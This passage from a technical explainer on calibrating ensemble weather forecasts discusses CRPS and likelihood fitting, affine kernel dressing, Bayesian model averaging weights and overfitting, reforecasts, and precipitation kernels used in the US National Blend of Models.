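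Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, looked for the cause of such differences. They used the European Centre's temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe from 2011 to 2016, at lead times of up to four days, and again fitted one distribution around a corrected ensemble mean. With a Gaussian, neither criterion gave calibrated forecasts. At an Alpine station one day ahead, the likelihood fit's PIT histogram had a hump in the middle. The CRPS fit's histogram was better in the middle but had peaks near both ends, because too many observations fell in the tails of the forecast distribution.

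When they replaced the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, the CRPS and likelihood fits became almost identical and both were much better calibrated. Over all stations and lead times, the t distribution had a better ignorance score than the Gaussian in 93% of the CRPS fits and 97% of the likelihood fits. At 18 hours ahead, however, its tails were too heavy, and a logistic distribution, with tails heavier than the Gaussian's but lighter than the t distribution's, did best.

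Gebetsberger and colleagues confirmed the explanation using simulated data with known parameters. When outcomes came from a logistic distribution and the model was Gaussian, both criteria overestimated the spread parameter, and likelihood did so more. Some of this overestimate is only a difference in how the two distributions define their scale. When the model was also logistic, both criteria gave the right values, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between simulations. They therefore recommend neither criterion over the other, and they consider a clear difference between the two fits a sign that the distribution has the wrong shape. A forecaster can also apply this check to a dressed ensemble by comparing σ before and after the CRPS adjustment.

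Sometimes the criteria give similar estimates without any change of shape. For peak wind speeds, *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) fitted a distribution designed for extremes and found that the two sets of estimates differed by less than two standard errors.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that CRPS fitting can leave the tails poorly calibrated, in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They corrected the UK Met Office's three-day-ahead wind forecasts at 124 stations by minimising the CRPS. The resulting forecasts looked calibrated overall, but the forecast tail was too light in cases where the wind exceeded 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. More flexible models based on neural networks were not calibrated in the tail either.

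They then added penalties for bad tails to the CRPS. For their simplest model, a direct penalty on tail miscalibration reduced that miscalibration by 65%, but made overall calibration 187% worse and the CRPS 4.8% worse. Giving more weight in the CRPS to thresholds above 12.5 metres per second had much smaller side effects. It improved tail calibration by 45% and left the CRPS almost unchanged, but made overall calibration 14% worse. A user who cares about strong winds could choose σ by such a weighted score, although a single σ can improve one part of the distribution only by making another part worse.

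Researchers who train neural networks to issue probability forecasts also disagree about which score to use. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that the logarithmic score should be the standard for both training and evaluation, since classification models already train on it as cross-entropy. That argument is about consistency and doesn't address the score's sensitivity to outliers. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) compared the logarithmic score with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several variables, on two tasks of predicting the solutions of physical equations. The model trained on the logarithmic score performed up to 20 times worse. Such networks have far more parameters than a dressed ensemble, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about fitting one σ.

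### Blending in climatology

Changing the score is one way to keep a few very bad forecasts from inflating σ. Bröcker and Smith kept the ignorance score and changed the forecast instead. They defend the score's severity by arguing that it measures how fast a gambler's fortune grows when the gambler bets according to the forecast. A gambler who bet nothing on the outcome that occurred loses everything, so leaving the worst days out of the score would ignore the bankruptcies. Bröcker and Smith accept such adjustments during training, where they replaced densities that were numerically zero with the smallest density above zero, but they left the score unchanged for evaluation.

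Their protection is to mix the dressed forecast $p$ with the climatological density $q$:

$$r(y)=(1-\lambda)\,p(y)+\lambda\,q(y).$$

The fit chooses the climatology share $\lambda$ along with the other parameters. Whatever the dressed forecast does, $r(y)$ is at least $\lambda q(y)$, so

$$-\ln r(y)\;\le\;-\ln q(y)-\ln\lambda .$$

At Heligoland, an island in the German Bight, climatology's fitted share ten days ahead was 5.1%. The blended forecast could therefore score at most about 3 more than climatology alone on any day, whereas the unblended forecast could have scored any amount more. Since $r(y)$ is also at least $(1-\lambda)p(y)$, blending adds at most $-\ln 0.949$, or 0.05, to the score on days when the dressed forecast was good.

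In the ten-error example, suppose climatology is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5°C, centred on the forecast for simplicity. Maximum likelihood gives climatology a share of 15% and sets σ to 1.00°C instead of 2.12°C, because climatology accounts for the bad miss and the kernel describes only the nine ordinary errors. The average ignorance falls from 2.17 to 1.89. No single Gaussian kernel could improve the score this much, because the blended forecast has both a sharp centre and wide tails.

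Bröcker and Smith warn that the numerical fit may still stop at a poor solution, in which a very wide kernel covers the busts and climatology has almost no share. They suggest penalising large values of σ, or using a kernel that is exactly zero beyond some distance, so that only climatology can account for a bust. Neither was necessary for their data. The cap on ignorance is also only relative to climatology, so the blend's ignorance is still very large if the verification lies outside everything in the historical record, where $q$ is close to zero.

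### Silverman's rule

Dressing looks much like *kernel density estimation*, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through a sample of data, and statisticians have a ready formula for the kernel spread there. In the form that Bröcker and Smith use, Silverman's rule sets σ to the standard deviation of the sample multiplied by

$$h=\frac12\left(\frac{4}{3K}\right)^{1/5}.$$

For 51 members $h$ is 0.24, so the kernel spread is about a quarter of the ensemble's standard deviation. (The usual textbook rule for Gaussian data omits the factor of one half and gives 0.48.)

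Silverman's rule is meant for density estimation, where the data points and any future point come from the same source, as they would with a perfect ensemble, and the kernels only fill the gaps between the points. If the members have a standard deviation of 1°C while the ensemble mean typically misses by 2°C, the rule gives kernels with a spread of 0.24°C. The dressed forecast then has a standard deviation of 1.03°C, about half of what it should be. The rule doesn't use past errors, so it can't correct for the missing spread.

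Bröcker and Smith keep the factor $h$ only as a convenient unit. The rule is close to the best choice if an ensemble is perfect and Gaussian, so they use past performance to decide how far to depart from it.

### Affine kernel dressing

Their method, *affine kernel dressing*, changes the ensemble and the kernels together. It first replaces each member $x_i$ with

$$z_i=a\,x_i+r_2\,\bar x+r_1 ,$$

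where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean, and then places a Gaussian kernel on each $z_i$ with variance

$$\sigma^2=h^2\big(s_1+s_2\,a^2v\big),$$

where $v$ is the ensemble variance on that day. The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the scatter of the members, $r_1$ and $r_2$ correct the mean, $s_1$ sets the constant part of the kernel variance, and $s_2$ sets the part that changes with the ensemble's spread. The mean and variance of the dressed forecast are

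$$\mu=r_1+(a+r_2)\,\bar x,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y)=h^2s_1+a^2(1+h^2s_2)\,v .$$

To see how this narrows a wide ensemble, suppose 51 members have a standard deviation of 3°C where 2°C would be right. Plain dressing can only widen the forecast further. With $s_1=0$ and $s_2=1$, the dressed forecast's variance is $1.058\,a^2\times 9$, and setting it to 4 gives $a=0.65$. Choosing $r_2=0.35$ and $r_1=0$ leaves the mean unchanged. A member 3°C above the mean moves to 1.9°C above it, the kernel spread is 0.47°C, and the dressed forecast has a standard deviation of 2°C.

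The term with $\bar x$ distinguishes affine dressing from the regression in BMA. With exchangeable members, BMA has only one slope $b$, which controls both how much the forecast mean changes for each degree of the ensemble mean ($b$) and how much the forecast variance changes for each unit of ensemble variance ($b^2$). Affine dressing can move the members closer together without also moving the forecast mean towards the average, which BMA could not do for the overdispersive simulated ensemble of Raftery and colleagues. The separate parameters also largely meet Jewson's complaint that a single σ had to serve too many purposes.

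The best value of each parameter depends on the others. A smaller $a$ needs a wider kernel, for example, while a larger climatology share needs a narrower one. Bröcker and Smith therefore fit all the parameters at once by minimising the average ignorance numerically. The score can have several minima, some poor, so the starting point matters. They start by regressing the verifications on the ensemble mean, then choose a variance that roughly matches the squared residuals and set $s_2$ to 1.

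The best scaling of an ensemble also depends on its size. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) derives the scaling that gives a Gaussian ensemble the lowest expected CRPS before any dressing. With $K$ members, the rescaled ensemble should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K/(K+1)}$ times the typical error of the corrected ensemble mean. This factor is 0.82 for two members, 0.95 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Wang and Bishop's equal-distance formula gives a kernel variance of zero under the same condition. A scaling factor fitted to a small ensemble is therefore slightly wrong for a large one.

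### Heathrow, Heligoland and a perfect model

Bröcker and Smith tested affine dressing on the European Centre's 51-member forecasts of noon temperature at London Heathrow and Heligoland, for the years 2001 to 2005 and lead times of one to ten days. Climatology came from station records for 1981 to 2000, using only dates within 20 days of the forecast date. They compared affine dressing with three other methods:

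- standard kernel dressing, with one shift for all members and a kernel spread proportional to the ensemble's standard deviation;
- equal-weight BMA, with a fixed kernel spread;
- a single Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are linear functions of the ensemble's.

They divided the data into ten parts, fitted each method on nine and scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They expressed the uncertainty in two ways. The first, the range of the ten scores, probably overstates it because each part is short. The second, based on the scatter of all the individual daily scores, probably understates it because it treats the days as independent.

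At Heathrow, affine dressing was substantially better than standard dressing up to five days ahead, at least by the second measure, and beyond that it was still better in most of the ten parts. It was significantly better than the single Gaussian beyond three days. Its advantage over BMA was less clear and appeared mainly at medium and long lead times. The results for Heligoland were similar, except that affine dressing beat the single Gaussian by a wider margin and beat BMA only at longer lead times.

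Bröcker and Smith attribute the advantage over the single Gaussian partly to the shape of the ensembles. They measured the kurtosis of each ensemble and found that the members were especially non-Gaussian about four days ahead. At Heligoland, where affine dressing won by more, they stayed so up to ten days. The comparison was not quite even, because every method except the single Gaussian had climatology blended in. Under the ignorance score, this blending alone limits the largest daily penalties, so it may explain some of the gain, but the test cannot separate the two effects.

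The third test used the Lorenz-63 system. Bröcker and Smith added noise to simulated observations, built 50-member ensembles from them and used the same equations for the forecasts and the truth, so the model had no faults. The ensembles had the right spread, and affine and standard dressing scored about equally well. The fitted $a$ was close to 1, so the extra parameters did little harm when the ensembles needed no correction. Both kernel methods clearly beat the single Gaussian at longer lead times, when the ensembles became strongly non-Gaussian. Here the better shape of the kernel forecasts is a more convincing explanation for their advantage, because the ensembles were reliable and the archive was large.

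### How closely should the width follow the ensemble?

The fitted parameters for Heathrow at 120 hours explain the difference between affine dressing and BMA. Both methods had almost the same mean, with a slope of 0.99 for affine dressing and 1.0 for BMA. Their variances, in squared degrees, were

$$\text{affine: }\;1.93+0.53\,v,\qquad \text{BMA: }\;0.17+1.0\,v .$$

The ensemble variance $v$ averaged 3.76 at this lead time, where both formulas give about 3.93. On individual days they differ:

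| Ensemble variance on the day | Forecast standard deviation, affine | Forecast standard deviation, BMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6°C | 1.1°C |
| 3.76 (average) | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |
| 10 | 2.7°C | 3.2°C |

BMA adds a small amount to each day's full ensemble variance. It can't scale that variance down, because the variance slope must be the square of the mean slope, and the mean needed a slope of 1. Affine dressing passes on only about half of the daily change in ensemble variance. Its better ignorance scores suggest that the ensemble exaggerates the difference between predictable and unpredictable days, and that forecasts should often be less confident than a small ensemble spread implies.

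Part of this exaggeration is unavoidable. Even if 51 members are drawn from exactly the right Gaussian, their variance typically differs from the true variance by about 20% by chance. A forecaster should therefore adjust an unusually high or low ensemble variance towards the average, and adjust it more for smaller ensembles.

The fit had also moved far from Silverman's rule. The constant of 1.93 alone corresponds to a kernel spread of 1.4°C, whereas the rule would have given 0.47°C on a day with average ensemble variance, close to the 0.41°C that BMA used.

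The Heathrow result supports freeing the variance from the slope of the mean, but it is much weaker evidence that σ has to change from day to day. With $s_2=0$ the kernel spread is constant, and the forecast variance is $h^2s_1+a^2v$. Since $r_2$ can correct the mean separately, the fit can still have $h^2s_1=1.93$ and $a^2=0.53$, which matches the Heathrow formula exactly. For the same forecast variance, a changing σ only alters how much comes from the scatter of the members and how much from the width of the kernels, and so how smooth the forecast is. This would matter most for a small ensemble on a day when the members lie far apart, because a kernel that suits ordinary days would then leave deep gaps between them.

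The best link between ensemble variance and forecast variance can be weaker still. In the pressure forecasts of Gneiting and colleagues, the coefficient on the ensemble variance was mostly negligible, so the forecast was about equally wide every day. In one 40-day training window, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was only 0.11, against 0.33 for the whole half-year. When they did not allow negative weights, the fit dropped the redundant members. They then computed the variance from the remaining members, and the coefficient was mostly above zero. Highly correlated members had apparently made the spread less informative.

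## How much past data does the fit need, and when do the weights overfit?

That weak correlation came from only 40 days of data, and a short window can distort any other parameter in the same way. With many parameters and few cases, a model *overfits*, meaning that it adapts to chance features of the training period. It then scores well on the training data and worse on new forecasts.

Full BMA estimates an intercept and a slope for each of the $K$ members, one kernel spread, and $K-1$ free weights, since the last weight follows from the others. That makes $2K+1+(K-1)=3K$ parameters. Simpler versions need far fewer:

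| Version | Parameters | With 16 members |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dressing: one bias shift, one kernel spread | 2 | 2 |
| BMA with exchangeable members | 3 | 3 |
| Affine kernel dressing with climatology | 6 | 6 |
| BMA with a bias shift per member | $2K$ | 32 |
| BMA with a regression per member | $3K$ | 48 |
| The same, with a kernel spread per member | $4K-1$ | 63 |

The number of cases depends on whether the forecaster pools stations. Raftery and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for the whole Pacific Northwest, so each day added a case for every station that reported. However, a shared regression cannot remove a bias specific to one valley. Pooling also adds less information than the same number of independent cases would, because errors at different stations are correlated.

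### Ten days or sixty?

A short training window adapts quickly when the weather regime or the relative quality of the members changes, but a long one estimates each parameter more precisely. Raftery and colleagues compared windows from 10 to 60 days in 5-day steps, scoring them all on the same verifications.

Raftery and colleagues chose a 25-day training window for temperature, and the results for sea level pressure supported the same length. As the window grew, the 90% intervals for temperature widened and their coverage rose, reaching 90.0% at 25 days and then continuing to rise. The error of the weighted mean fell substantially up to 25 days and then hardly changed. The CRPS also levelled off after 25 days, while the ignorance score fell sharply at first and then more slowly.

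Overfitting probably explains the narrow intervals from short windows. A regression line runs closer to the cases it was fitted to than to new ones. With two coefficients and $n$ independent cases, the mean squared error is about $(n-2)/n$ times the true error variance on the training data and about $(n+2)/n$ times on new data. If each day counted as one independent case, the fitted σ would be about 18% too small for new data with a ten-day window and about 8% too small with a 25-day window.

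The training windows reached further back than their lengths suggest because the archive had gaps. For the Packwood forecast of June 2000, the 25 training days ran from 16 April to 9 June, a span of 55 calendar days. Raftery and colleagues expected other variables, regions and lead times to need different window lengths, and knew of no automatic way to choose them.

### The Canadian ensemble

Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues, in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, applied BMA without pooling. To correct local effects that the model's grid could not resolve, they fitted each of 21 Canadian stations separately, and they also fitted each lead time from one to ten days separately. The ensemble had 16 members, eight versions of an older global model and eight of a newer one, GEM. With a 40-day window, each fit therefore had 40 cases to estimate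 15 free weights, a kernel spread and the bias corrections.

In one test, the method was refitted every day for a year from September 2003, with training windows of 25 to 80 days. The CRPS was best with windows of about 35 to 50 days and varied little within that range, but 25 days was clearly too short. With a 40-day window, correcting each member's average error improved the CRPS by about 0.2°C, and BMA improved it by another 0.2°C. Giving each member its own kernel spread made the forecasts slightly worse, presumably because 40 cases were too few to estimate 15 more parameters.

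At Montreal the weights could jump from one day to the next, although only one training case in 40 had changed. Members had high or low weights for a month or more at a time, and the members with high weights differed between adjacent lead times. About 75% of the roughly 120,000 weights in the study were small, while up to 500 or so were close to 1. But when Wilson and colleagues averaged the weights over all stations and the whole year, the 16 members had about equal weights.

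Wilson and colleagues considered overfitting, but thought some weights were more likely negligible because the members' forecasts were highly correlated, so a few members could supply most of the information. They noted that 80-day windows did not spread the weights more evenly, and that Raftery and colleagues had also found negligible weights, such as that of the redundant NGM member, with much larger samples.

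Each round of the EM algorithm multiplies the old weights, so a chance advantage compounds, and stopping early keeps the weights closer together. When Wilson and colleagues stopped the algorithm at a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the weights became more even and the CRPS on new forecasts improved by about 0.05°C. They judged the effect not significant and kept the original fit, but 0.05°C is not negligible, since it is a quarter of the improvement BMA had made over simple bias correction.

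### Hamill's objection

In *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”*, Hamill (2006) asked why a forecaster should discard most of an ensemble, and why a member should get a large weight one day and none the next. Hamill tested BMA on an ensemble whose correct weights were known.

The data were *reforecasts*, which are forecasts for past dates made with one unchanged model. A US global model from 1998 had produced a 15-member ensemble for every day since 1979. Hamill removed the unperturbed member, which was slightly more accurate, and kept the other 14, which differed only in their starting perturbations. Their errors had identical distributions, so the correct weight for each was 1/14. The forecasts were for the temperature four days ahead, about 1.5 kilometres above a point near Montreal.

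Hamill fitted BMA to the preceding 40 days, and separately to the 91 days around the forecast's calendar date in each of 22 other years, or 2,002 days in all. With 40 days, the weights became very unequal as the algorithm ran longer, and the likelihood of the training data rose while that of the test data fell. With 22 years, the weights stayed nearly equal and the test likelihood hardly fell.

| Training data | Weights | Skill (0 = climatology, 1 = perfect) |
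|---|---|---|
| 40 days | fitted | 0.35 |
| 40 days | equal | 0.38 |
| 22 years | fitted or equal | 0.41 |

Fitting the weights caused half of the skill loss from the short window. The other half must have come from noise in the regression coefficients and σ, so equal weights did not fully make up for the lack of a long archive.

Chance can easily produce unequal weights, as the earlier example of members A and B shows. In that example, each day's better member gave the verification twice the density that the other did. If the two members are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the correct weight for each is 0.5. Maximum likelihood gives member A the weight $3f-1$, limited to the range 0 to 1, where $f$ is the share of days on which A is better. Over 40 days, chance typically moves $f$ by 0.08 and the weight by 0.24. In more than a quarter of such windows, one member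 is better on at least 24 days and gets a weight of 0.8 or more. Over 2,002 days, the typical error in the weight falls to 0.03.

Correlation between members makes this worse, because the likelihood barely changes when weight shifts from one correlated member to another. Hamill agreed that correlation probably contributed to the Canadian weights, but argued that 40 days were too few to estimate it properly. The 22-year test supports his argument, because correlated members did not get extreme weights with that much data. The 80-day windows that Wilson and colleagues had cited were still short.

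Hamill's members were alike by construction, but the Canadian ones came from 16 versions of two models, and some of the differences between them were real. GEM members received more weight at short lead times in summer. When Wilson and colleagues added the unperturbed forecast and a higher-resolution version of GEM, the CRPS improved by up to nearly 0.1°C, with the largest gain four days ahead and a negligible gain beyond a week. The higher-resolution forecast had by far the largest average weight one day ahead, but by day 9 its weight was similar to the other members'. Weights averaged over many stations and days can therefore show useful differences between models, even though a single station's weights on a single day are mostly noise.

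Wilson and colleagues published a reply, which Fraley and colleagues cite on constraining the fit for exchangeable members. The original paper had already recommended equal weights for members that differ only in their starting conditions. The remaining disagreement is about whether 16 versions of two models are distinct enough to need 16 weights. On this evidence, two weights, one for each model, would have been a safer choice. Canada kept BMA, which Wilson (2020) lists among the country's operational tools for post-processing ensembles.

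### Grouping members

Fraley and colleagues tested grouping on a combination of two systems at the University of Washington. One had eight members that started from the analyses of different centres, and the other had 80 exchangeable members. Grouping reduced the number of parameters for the 88 members from 264 to 27.

One-day-ahead temperature forecasts at 590 stations in 2007, fitted with a 30-day window, had a CRPS of 1.48°C whether or not the 80 members were grouped. Without grouping, the 80 weights fluctuated noisily, but their sum was nearly the same as in the grouped fit.

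This seems to contradict Hamill, who found a clear loss from fitting weights to exchangeable members. The amount of data probably explains the difference. The test contained about 470 cases a day, so a 30-day window held roughly 14,000, whereas Hamill had 40. Members also differ less after one day than after four, so how the weight is divided among them matters less. Grouping was still worthwhile because it removed noise and took much less computing.

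The weights *between* the groups did matter. The raw eight-member ensemble had a CRPS of 1.96°C, and adding the 80 weaker members worsened it to 2.64°C. After BMA, the CRPS was 1.55°C for the eight members alone and 1.48°C for the combination, so the weaker members improved the forecast once they had a suitable correction and weight.

### Missing members

A combined ensemble also loses members, sometimes for weeks, when computers or communications fail. In the Washington archive of two-day temperature forecasts, 16.2% of the cases in 2006 and 6.4% in 2007 lacked at least one of the eight members. Dropping these cases would waste training data.

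Fraley and colleagues change the expectation step so that it divides the credit for each case only among the members available that day. The credits then add up to the total weight of those members instead of 1, so a case with missing members has somewhat less influence on the fit.

If some members are missing on the day of the forecast, their values can be filled in with the mean of the other members or estimated from past correlations. On 4 July 2007, five of the eight members were missing for the Seattle–Tacoma airport, and the other three forecast 25.8, 27.6 and 25.9°C. Estimating the missing values from past correlations gave values between 25.2 and 26.7°C. Fraley and colleagues recommend a simpler option, which adds 0.0001 to each weight, in case all the available members have weights close to zero, and then rescales the weights of the available members to add up to 1. All the options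 scored within 0.02°C of each other in CRPS, so the choice matters little when gaps are this rare.

### Pulling the weights together

When members are distinct but data are scarce, a forecaster can keep separate weights and pull them towards equality. Hamill suggests ignoring the correlations between members and setting

$$w_k=\frac{1/s_k^2}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2},$$

where $s_k$ is the root-mean-square error of member $k$ after bias correction. For the five members at Packwood this gives weights from 0.17 to 0.22, while the fitted ones ran from 0.03 to 0.38. The three members that started from US analyses get 0.64 together, close to their fitted total of 0.68. The formula is stable, but it would go wrong if an ensemble contained many near-copies of one model, because each copy would get a full share.

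Another way is to mix the fitted weights with equal ones, for example $(1-c)\,w_k+c/K$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Setting $c$ to 0.5 changes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015), in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, add a "wisdom of the crowds" parameter to BMA for cases with few past outcomes and many competing models. They report more accurate forecasts of the 2012 US presidential election and of US unemployment.

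Equal weights are a strong competitor to fitted weights when there are few past outcomes to learn from. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, reviewed five studies of economic forecasts. The simple average beat BMA in four of them, and BMA's error was 5% higher on average. Economic series provide few outcomes, so the fitted weights are probably as noisy as those fitted to a short window of weather data.

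A Bayesian fit pulls the weights together without a separate parameter. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws many plausible sets of weights and spreads, in proportion to how well each explains the data, and the forecast averages over them. In the two-member example, suppose A was better on 24 of 40 days. The best-fitting weight for A is 0.8, but the data are less than 2.3 times as likely under that weight as under equal weights. Averaging over all possible weights, with none favoured in advance, gives A a weight of 0.72.

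This fit takes more computation than the EM algorithm and predicted about as well in a 2008 comparison by Vrugt and colleagues. Its main benefit is the range it puts around each weight, which would have given users of the Canadian ensemble a reason not to read much into a weight near 1.

### Upgrades and seasons

When we fit weights on a sliding window, we assume that the recent past resembles the days being forecast, and a model upgrade breaks this assumption. After the European Centre's upgrade of 12 May 2026, a 40-day window for ten-day forecasts would have mixed forecasts from the old and new versions until the end of June.

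Suppose an upgrade removes a cold bias of 1°C. When half the window comes from the new version, the correction still adds 0.5°C, so the forecasts are 0.5°C too warm. The training errors also scatter around two different averages, which adds 0.25 squared degrees to the kernel variance. Both faults last until the old forecasts have left the window, so they last longer with a longer window.

Seasonal change causes the same problem more slowly. In Wilson and colleagues' nine-day forecasts, the regression left a cold bias in spring and a warm one in autumn, while subtracting each member's average error left almost none. The bias comes from the regression slope. If the normal temperature rises by 0.2°C a day, a forecast for nine days ahead should be 5.7°C above the average of a 40-day window, because the forecast date is 28.5 days after the middle of the window. With a slope of 0.7, the regression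 predicts only 4.0°C of that rise, so the forecast is 1.7°C too cold. With an 80-day window, the error is 2.9°C.

The two biases partly cancelled in the rank histogram for the whole year, so a forecaster who checked only that histogram would have missed them. Wilson and colleagues suggested giving recent cases more weight in the fit, or using data from the same season in several years.

### Reforecasts

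Reforecasts provide such multi-year data without mixing model versions. In *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, Hamill and Hagedorn (2007) used reforecasts from the 1998 US model and the European Centre's 2005 model. According to the slides for that work, they calibrated each forecast with reforecasts from within two weeks of the same calendar date. With twenty years of daily reforecasts, that window would provide 580 training days, all from the right season.

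The benefit of more training data depends on the forecast. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) found that temperature forecasts a few days ahead did not need large training sets, while longer-range temperature forecasts and precipitation forecasts benefited from them. The temperature result is plausible because estimating the average bias takes fewer days when daily errors vary less. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 1.5°C, 30 independent days determine the average bias to within about 0.3°C. At long range, where the standard deviation might be 5°C, the same 30 days leave an uncertainty of 0.9°C, and 580 days reduce it to 0.2°C.

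A long archive can compensate for an old model. Hamill and colleagues found that the calibrated 1998 model had more skill than the European Centre's much newer uncalibrated model, but the newer model was far better when both were calibrated.

The drawback of reforecasts is the computing they require. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that a centre must repeat them after every significant change to the model. AI weather models need far less computing per forecast, so repeating the reforecasts is easier. But these models learned from the weather of past decades, and they are likely to forecast those years better than new ones. A kernel fitted to such reforecasts would be too narrow, so its training data should come only from years that the AI model did not learn from.

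## What changes when the forecast is of rain, wind, several places at once, or an election?

A Gaussian kernel is symmetric and puts some probability on every value, however low. Errors in temperature and sea level pressure are close enough to that shape, but errors in rainfall are not. If a member forecasts 1 mm of rain and the kernel spread is 3 mm, the Gaussian gives a 37% chance of negative rainfall. It also gives no probability to exactly zero, which is often the most common outcome. Wind speed cannot be negative either, and forecast errors are larger for strong winds than for weak ones.

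Most of BMA stays the same when the kernel changes. The expectation step needs only the density that each kernel gave to the verification, so the forecaster can use any distribution that suits the quantity and calculate the weights and credits as before.

### A rain kernel in two parts

Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, split the kernel into a chance of no rain and a distribution for the amount if it does rain. For a member that forecasts the amount $x_k$, the chance of a dry day follows a logistic regression:

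$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{dry})}{\Pr(\text{rain})}=a_{0k}+a_{1k}\,x_k^{1/3}+a_{2k}\,\delta_k ,$$

where $\delta_k$ is 1 if the member forecasts no rain at all and 0 otherwise. If it rains, the cube root of the amount has a *gamma distribution*, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers, with mean and variance

$$\mu_k=b_{0k}+b_{1k}\,x_k^{1/3},\qquad \sigma_k^2=c_0+c_1x_k .$$

They arrived at the cube root by trial, after finding that a gamma distribution fitted to the raw amounts described heavy rain poorly.

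The variance formula replaces the single σ of the temperature version, so the kernel now widens as the forecast amount rises. Converting from the cube-root scale back to millimetres widens it further. For example, if σ is 0.5 on the cube-root scale for two kernels, the one with a mean of 1 runs from 0.1 to 3.4 mm within one σ of the mean, and the one with a mean of 2 runs from 3.4 to 15.6 mm. The predictive distribution is therefore wide even when all nine members forecast the same heavy rain.

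Fitting starts with a logistic regression for each member, which gives the $a$ coefficients, and a linear regression on the wet cases, which gives the $b$ coefficients. The EM algorithm then estimates the weights together with $c_0$ and $c_1$, which all members share. With nine members, the model has 55 parameters, compared with 27 in the temperature version. About 196 stations reported each day, so the 30-day window that Sloughter and colleagues chose held roughly 5,900 cases.

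They tested the method on two-day forecasts of daily rain in the Pacific Northwest in 2003 and 2004, using a nine-member version of the University of Washington ensemble. On 19 May 2003 all nine members forecast a dry day at Port Angeles. BMA gave a 17% chance of rain, and 0.5 mm fell. On 26 January 2003 the members forecast between 0.3 and 3 mm for Bremerton. BMA's median was 0.8 mm and its 90th percentile was 8 mm, and 6.6 mm fell.

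Over the two years, the CRPS was 1.4 mm for BMA, 1.9 mm for the raw ensemble and 2.0 mm for climatology. BMA's 90% intervals, which start at zero, covered 91.1% of the observations. They were only 5% narrower than climatology's, compared with 66% narrower for temperature.

The next table gives the Brier skill for different amounts, where 0 is as good as climatology and 1 is perfect. The logistic regression in the last column uses the cube root of the ensemble mean and needs a separate fit for every threshold.

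| Daily rain above | Counting members | BMA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | −0.18 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 13 mm | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 38 mm | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 64 mm | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 102 mm | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Sloughter and colleagues stress that BMA did better than logistic regression for heavy rain. They explain that BMA fits one model to all the data, while a regression for 64 mm has very few cases above the threshold to learn from. That is convincing, but for the same amounts BMA was hardly better than counting the uncorrected members. It clearly improved on that count for light and moderate rain, where simple logistic regression did about as well or slightly better.

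### Dressing in the US National Blend of Models

The US National Weather Service combines forecasts from many models, its own and other centres', in a product called the National Blend of Models. For its rain forecasts, Hamill and Scheuerer (2018), in *Probabilistic Precipitation Forecast Postprocessing Using Quantile Mapping and Rank-Weighted Best-Member Dressing*, kept the Gaussian kernel and put most of the effort into correcting the members before dressing them. The steps are:

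1. Correct each member by *quantile mapping*, which replaces the forecast amount with the observed amount that has the same rank in the local record. Near Ithaca, New York, a summer forecast of 5 mm in six hours exceeds 91% of the model's past forecasts. The amount that exceeds 91% of the observations is 2.5 mm, so the forecast becomes 2.5 mm.
2. Do the same with the forecasts for 25 grid points around the location, which makes the ensemble 25 times as large and allows for storms in slightly the wrong place.
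3. Sort all the values and weight each rank by how often it was closest to the observed rain in the past.
4. Place a Gaussian kernel on each value, with a spread that grows with the amount.

The third step weights the members by the share of cases in which each was best. Fortin and Favre expected this kind of weighting to give the wrong variance, but here it needs to correct less because the mapping and the neighbouring grid points have already changed the spread. Hamill and Scheuerer applied the method to the US, Canadian and European ensembles for April to June 2016, and each ensemble's corrected forecasts were generally reliable. Combining the three gave about the same skill as the European ensemble alone.

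Hamill, Stovern and Smith (2023), in *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using Long Time Series*, revised the method for the 31-member US ensemble, which the second step expands to 775 values. They built the quantile mapping from reforecasts for 2002 to 2019 instead of the previous 60 days. They also gave the lowest and highest values their own kernels, because observations closest to an outer value often lie beyond it. The kernel for a highest value of 15 mm is centred at about 20 mm, and the kernel for a lowest value of 4 mm at about 3 mm. They suspected that a gamma kernel would fit slightly better than a Gaussian but did not try one. With 775 values, most kernels are narrow and have close neighbours, so their shape matters much less than with nine members.

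Stovern, Hamill and Smith (2023), in the second part of *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using Long Time Series*, measured what each step contributed, using forecasts from December 2017 to November 2019. For the chance of measurable rain one day ahead in the eastern United States, the full method raised the Brier skill from about 0.1 to 0.37 in the warm season and from 0.4 to 0.54 in the cool season. Almost all of this gain came from quantile mapping. Weighting and dressing added little skill, though they corrected low probabilities that the mapping had made too low. None of the steps made forecasts of more than 25 mm in six hours more reliable.

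The weights and kernels came from the same two years as the test, so the test may slightly overstate even their small contribution. The method can also remove a correct signal. In July 2019 a storm system dropped 75 mm of rain on parts of Missouri and Iowa in six hours. The raw ensemble had given about an 80% chance of rain near the western side of the system, and post-processing cut this to about 10%, probably because the surrounding grid points were dry.

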